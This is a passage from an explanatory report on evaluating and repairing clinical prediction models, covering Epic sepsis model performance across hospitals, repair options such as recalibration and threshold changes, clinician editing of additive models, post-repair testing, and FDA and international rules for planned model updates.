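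| Health system | AUROC | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 5.9% | 39% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 7.1% | 44% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.7% | 72% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 2.2% | 60% | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and the second scored higher at every site. Differences between patients can't explain this improvement. But Epic changed several parts of the model at once, and all four health systems had retrained it, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

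Wong and colleagues suspect that the second version is better at predicting sepsis that starts outside the hospital, which usually shows up in the emergency department. The table fits this explanation, but Michigan and Oregon also treat more complex patients. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

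Comparisons within one health system avoid some of these problems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next 8 hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The researchers think ranking patients by risk is harder in intensive care because nearly everyone there is at high risk. If so, a hospital with more intensive care patients could get a lower AUROC even if nothing was wrong with the model or its data.

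Dutta and colleagues also tested the second version on the same 198,494 encounters using three common definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. They found no drift in performance over the six-month study. They report that the second version's performance, unlike the first's, mostly held up when they counted only predictions made before treatment. However, counting only predictions made before the first lactate test lowered one AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, so the second version's performance may still partly reflect clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis.

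### How much of Epic's gap can be explained

Epic's AUROC figures and Michigan's differed by 0.13 to 0.20. At Michigan, changing which predictions were counted lowered the first version's AUROC by 0.25, from 0.87 to 0.62. Across Wong and colleagues' four health systems, its AUROC varied by up to 0.19 under a single definition of sepsis. Either the choice of predictions or the change of health system could account for most or all of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, but these results don't show how much each contributed.

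Outside researchers could not answer the question with Zhang and colleagues' method, because they would need to reweight the original patient records, which came from three health care organisations that Epic has not named. The researchers would also need a measure other than AUROC and a causal graph that included how doctors decide to test for sepsis and how hospitals bill for it.

A simpler test could answer part of the question. Michigan could evaluate the same predictions for the same patients twice, once with Epic's billing-code definition and timing, and once with the clinical criteria. Any difference in AUROC would come from the definitions of sepsis and its onset. If Epic's definition raised the AUROC at Michigan to about 0.80, there would be little reason to attribute the drop to Michigan's patients or equipment. If the AUROC stayed near 0.63, the researchers would have to look for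 other differences between Michigan and the hospitals where Epic developed the model.

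## Repairing the system and checking the repair

A repair should remove the cause of the errors, and the same symptom can require different repairs. A hospital with too many false alerts might need to fix a unit conversion, or it might need the developer to train a new model.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | Who can do it | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, late or missing values | Correct the data feed | Hospital | Other software that uses the same feed may break |
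| Patients ranked well, but risks too high or too low | Recalibrate | Usually the developer | Alert numbers change unless the threshold changes too |
| Threshold unsuited to the ward | Move the threshold | Hospital if the software allows it, otherwise the developer | More false alarms or more missed patients |
| Label that measures the wrong thing | Change the label and retrain | Developer | Worse predictions of the old label |
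| Too few patients of some kind | Add data and retrain | Developer, using hospitals' cases | Delay, and possibly new errors in other groups |
| Spurious correlation | Remove the misleading signal from the input, or retrain against it | Hospital for the input, developer for retraining | Lower accuracy wherever the signal was a useful clue |
| Harmful pattern in a readable model | Edit the model | Developer, with clinicians | Worse fit to past records |
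| Errors in patients whom staff can recognise | Restrict use | Hospital or developer | Those patients may get slower or poorer care |
| Serious fault with no adequate repair | Withdraw the system | Hospital or developer | Patients lose the benefits too |

Few hospitals can retrain a commercial model, although Epic's second sepsis model is an exception. But hospitals can often change the data a model receives. If a model relies on the metal markers that show left and right on X-rays, Liu and colleagues suggest standardising where technicians place the markers, removing them, or adding them digitally.

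Developers who can't get more examples of a rare group can give the existing ones more weight in training. But if 20 patients count five times each, the model still learns from only 20 patients, and any wrong label among them also counts five times.

Recalibration changes the stated risks without retraining the model. Suppose that only 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate. Their predicted odds are 0.25 and their actual odds are 0.111, so the developer divides every patient's predicted odds by 2.25. A predicted risk of 50% then becomes 31%. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC, so recalibration can't fix a model's poor ranking of patients.

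Restricting use works only if staff can identify the affected patients before the model runs. If they can't, withdrawing the system is safer, but Liu and colleagues note that removing it suddenly can also cause harm. They suggest agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum performance below which the hospital takes the system out of use immediately.

A hospital needs to measure detection in enough patients that chance alone rarely triggers a hard stop. Suppose a system's true detection rate is 80%, the hard stop is 70%, and the hospital checks 50 patients with the disease each month. The measured rate will fall below 70% by chance in about 3% of months, which gives a 31% chance of at least one unnecessary shutdown in a year.

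### When a repair only trades one error for another

Changing the threshold is quick and can seem to fix the problem. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, lowering the threshold might raise sensitivity from 80% to 90% but cut specificity from 90% to 80%.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease found | 80 | 90 |
| Patients with the disease missed | 20 | 10 |
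| False alarms | 90 | 180 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 810 | 720 |
| Alerts that are right | 47% | 33% |

The hospital finds 10 more patients but also gets 90 more false alarms. The model is no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, so the hospital has reduced missed cases only by accepting more false alarms. Nine more false alarms for each additional patient found may still be worthwhile if the disease is a stroke and a false alarm means one extra scan, but not if a false alarm means surgery.

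A retrained model may also find more patients only because it raises more false alarms. Suppose the developer trains a new model and reports that sensitivity has risen from 80% to 90%. The hospital should ask how many false alarms the new model raises, then lower the old model's threshold until it raises equally many. If the old model also finds 90 patients at that threshold, retraining achieved nothing. If the new model finds 90 patients with only 90 false alarms, it is better.

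### Penalising reliance on an irrelevant feature

Explanations usually help developers find a fault, but developers can also build them into the repair. In a method known as "right for the right reasons", experts mark the parts of each training image that should not matter, such as ink on the skin. The developer then retrains the network with a penalty for relying on those parts:

total loss = Σ prediction error + λ × Σ (m × ∂S/∂x)²

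Here m is 1 for a pixel that the experts marked as irrelevant and 0 for any other pixel. S is the model's score, and ∂S/∂x is the gradient that the simplest saliency maps use. A higher λ makes the penalty stronger.

A model with two inputs shows why this can work. Let its melanoma score be:

S = w₁ × ragged edge + w₂ × ink

Each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose that every melanoma in the training data has both a ragged edge and ink, and every harmless mole has neither. Three different sets of weights then fit the data perfectly:

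| Edge weight w₁ | Ink weight w₂ | Score for training melanomas | Score for a smooth, harmless mole with ink | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | λ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25λ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty column shows the penalty for one image. Ordinary training does not favor the last row over the others, and more photographs of the same kind would not change that. The penalty favors the last row because the gradient with respect to ink is w₂, which is zero only in that row.

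In this example, the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy because the edge predicts melanoma as well as the ink does. In a real clinic, ink might add information, since surgeons tend to mark the moles that worry them. A model that ignores ink would then do worse on the clinic's old photographs, even if it did better elsewhere. If developers stopped Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network from recognising hospitals, its score on the mixed images should also fall. A lower score on the original test set therefore doesn't prove that the repair failed, and developers have to test the model on cases in which the misleading signal no longer predicts the disease.

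With this method, experts can mark ink, but they can't outline a blur that covers the whole image or a signal that nobody has noticed. Covering one clue may also leave others. For example, a penalty on the metal markers alone would leave a pneumonia model many other ways to recognise the hospital.

The penalty can also be low while the network still uses the ink, because the gradient can be close to zero when the network is nearly certain. A saliency map made from the same gradients would then not highlight the ink, because training pushed those gradients toward zero, even though adding or removing all of the ink would still change the answer. The developer should therefore check the repair by changing the images and running the model again.

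Winkler and colleagues' photographs of the same moles with and without ink would make a good test. After a successful repair, ink should add few or no false alarms. The network should still detect nearly all the unmarked melanomas, because a network that classified every mole as harmless would also have no false alarms.

### Clinicians editing a model's curves

Some readable models can be repaired by hand, with no retraining. A generalised additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues used to re-examine the pneumonia records, gives each input its own curve:

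log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The starting value β₀ is the same for everyone, and each curve f shows how much one input raises or lowers the risk. Because the model only adds the curves together, changing the temperature curve doesn't affect the blood pressure curve.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets people edit these curves. The user can drag part of a curve, flatten it, join two points with a straight line or force it to keep rising. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those the edit affects and for chosen groups such as women. It also records each edit with a reason and lets the user undo edits.

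A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children should receive treatment for sepsis, built from the records of 26,564 patients. The temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F (35.6°C), so the model rated a child at that temperature as higher risk than a colder one. The physician knew of no physiological reason for this and smoothed out the peak. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before treating for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip, fearing that the model would otherwise make sick children look healthier than they were.

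Editing the risk curve for breathing rate took more care. The curve rose and fell at rates above normal, where the physician expected risk only to rise. A straight line would have removed the dips, but also a flat stretch at breathing rates typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast without having sepsis. So the team made the smallest change that kept the curve from falling.

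The physician also raised the predicted risk for patients with very low blood pressure readings, although many of those readings were probably measurement errors. This will cause some false alarms, which the physician preferred to missed cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues point out that the same choice would be wrong in prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms much more harmful.

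The team then edited the pneumonia model from Caruana and colleagues' 2015 study. Its predicted risk of death dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The drop could have been due to chance, since there were few such patients, or people who live that long may be unusually resilient. The physicians did not want to deny care to very old people on such weak evidence, so the team set their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients.

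The edit affected only 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program, and the model now wrongly classified 2 of them as likely to die. Accuracy therefore fell by about 7 percentage points among those affected, but by only 0.04 percentage points overall. The 28 were disproportionately women, because women live longer.

The team removed the effect of the asthma input, so that having asthma neither raised nor lowered the predicted risk. The edit could not shift this effect onto related inputs such as wheezing, as retraining without asthma could. Wang and colleagues call the change conservative, because the true risk for these patients may be above average. In the earlier invented example, the edit would raise the predicted risk from 5% to the average of 11%, still far below the 20% who would die without intensive care.

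These results show how the edits changed the models, but not whether the edits helped patients. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, so the small loss of accuracy was not measured on new cases. Fit to old records is also a poor measure of an edit like the one for asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, so correcting the pattern makes the model fit the records worse. Only data on how patients fare with different care could show the benefit.

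Editors can also disagree. When Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a loan model, five thought that one odd-looking part of a curve made sense. Two of those five changed it anyway, for different reasons. One participant worried that the program would let people add whatever relationship they wanted. A hospital could reduce that risk by having a second clinician review each edit and its recorded reason before the new version goes into use.

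### Testing the repaired version

A repaired model is a new model, and it may have faults that the old one didn't. Five checks cover the likeliest problems.

1. The original failures. The team runs the saved inputs through the new version. If the errors are still there, the repair has failed. If they are gone, the model may only have memorised those cases.
2. Fresh cases of the same kind. These must have played no part in the repair. Thirty fresh cases without an error sound reassuring, but a model that still failed in 9% of such cases would have about a 6% chance of passing this test.
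3. Other groups of patients. The team compares both versions on the same people. If the new one corrects 30 mistakes and makes 20 new ones, accuracy improves by 10 patients, but the team should find out whether the 20 have something in common.
4. An outside site. A repair may suit only the scanners and habits of the hospital that asked for it.
5. A silent run. The new version makes predictions on live data, but staff don't see them.

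A silent run can reveal faults that saved cases can't, such as a measurement that arrives an hour late or in a unit that the new version misreads. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, the hospital needs roughly 60 patients with the disease. If 1 in 10 patients has it, the hospital needs to follow about 600 patients.

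Staff may still be responding to the old version's alerts during the silent run, which can make the new version's correct predictions look like false alarms. The run also can't show how staff will react to the new alerts, so the hospital has to keep monitoring the new version after release and be able to switch back to the old one.

Explanations shown to clinicians also need retesting after a repair, because a method that described the old model faithfully may not describe the new one faithfully. Staff who have learned the old model's weaknesses need to know which of them have changed.

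### Tracing the cause or adding more data

Developers can reasonably skip the investigation and retrain on more cases when those cases are easy to collect, the labels are right and the only problem is that the model was trained on too few patients. More cases don't fix a label that measures the wrong thing, so adding more bills to the training data would not have repaired the cost algorithm.

Even when a model fails on a group of patients because it was trained on too few examples of them, knowing which group it is saves work. If the group makes up 2% of patients, 10,000 new cases chosen at random will include about 200 from it. A developer who knows the group can look for those 200 directly and have experts label only them instead of all 10,000.

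In the intensive care experiment by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, restoring the missing older patients worked better than retraining on both regions' data. This result favours tracing the cause, but it comes from a single test with a fault the researchers had introduced themselves. A team facing an unknown fault could spend weeks investigating the wrong cause.

When labelling practice is the main problem, Gordaliza and colleagues advise hospitals to standardise how experts outline lesions. When the main problem is the scanner, they recommend making images from different scanners more alike. They did not test whether either repair restores the lost performance. They also warn that focusing on the largest cause could lead a team to overlook rare failures in minority groups.

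A project at the University of Southern California (USC) aims to automate the path from error to repair. Tang (2026), in *Making Medical AI More Reliable*, reports that it started in August 2026 with nearly $900,000 from the US National Science Foundation and will last three years. Ruishan Liu of USC leads it with Ruoxi Jia and Wenjie Xiong of Virginia Tech. They plan to build three parts:

- algorithms that identify the data behind a failure, work out why those data caused it and choose the most cost-effective repair, with language models suggesting possible causes;
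- a record of where every data sample came from and how software changed it, so that a team can trace an error to a scanner setting or a processing step;
- a program that runs the whole process and asks medical experts to approve important repairs.

The researchers plan to test the system mainly in radiation oncology, which combines scans, treatment plans and years of patient records, and to make it free for others to use and modify. The project has not yet produced results. The most useful experiment would be to give one team the system's diagnosis of a model's errors and another team the same budget for extra data, then compare the repaired models on new patients. Any causes suggested by a language model would need testing like any other hypothesis.

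### How regulators handle updates

A developer who has found and tested a repair may still need permission to release it. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the FDA. This requirement protects patients from careless updates but also keeps the faulty version in use for longer.

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The developer submits the plan along with the device, and can then make the changes it covers without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that a plan should contain:

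- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for making it, including the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results that count as a pass, and how users will be told;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The current version of this guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, has the same three parts. It is final but, like other FDA guidance, consists of recommendations.

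The 2024 text gives an invented example of a plan that guards against trading one error for another. The developer of an intensive care monitor wants to retrain its model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires significantly fewer false alarms and sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. If each version were instead allowed to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points.

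In the same example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The developer can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan didn't include it. In another example, the developer of software for ventilator settings makes a planned change but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

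Plans therefore suit repairs that a developer can foresee, such as adding patients from a rare group or supporting a new scanner. They are less useful for unexpected problems, such as discovering that the label measures the wrong thing. Fixing that would probably require a new submission, because the planned tests would be based on the old label. The FDA also expects changes to stay within the device's intended use.

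Hospitals need to know when a model has changed. The 2024 text recommends that the product's labelling state that the device has a plan for changes, and describe changes once the developer has made them, along with current performance. Its questions include whether developers will rerun past patients' data through the new version and tell users if a result differs in a way that matters for care, and whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version.

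Other countries are moving in the same direction. The US, Canadian and British regulators agreed on five principles in MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) followed in August 2026 with *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which covers medical software in general. Under this document, a plan should include a way to block any change that fails its preset tests. The document isn't binding, and the IMDRF notes that some countries may not accept these plans. Australia has issued draft guidance for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

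Some US rules are also unfinished. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. The agency aims to complete it during the 2027 fiscal year and also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how to evaluate generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards. The answers will also affect repairs, because changing a language model's prompt or documents can alter its output without any retraining.
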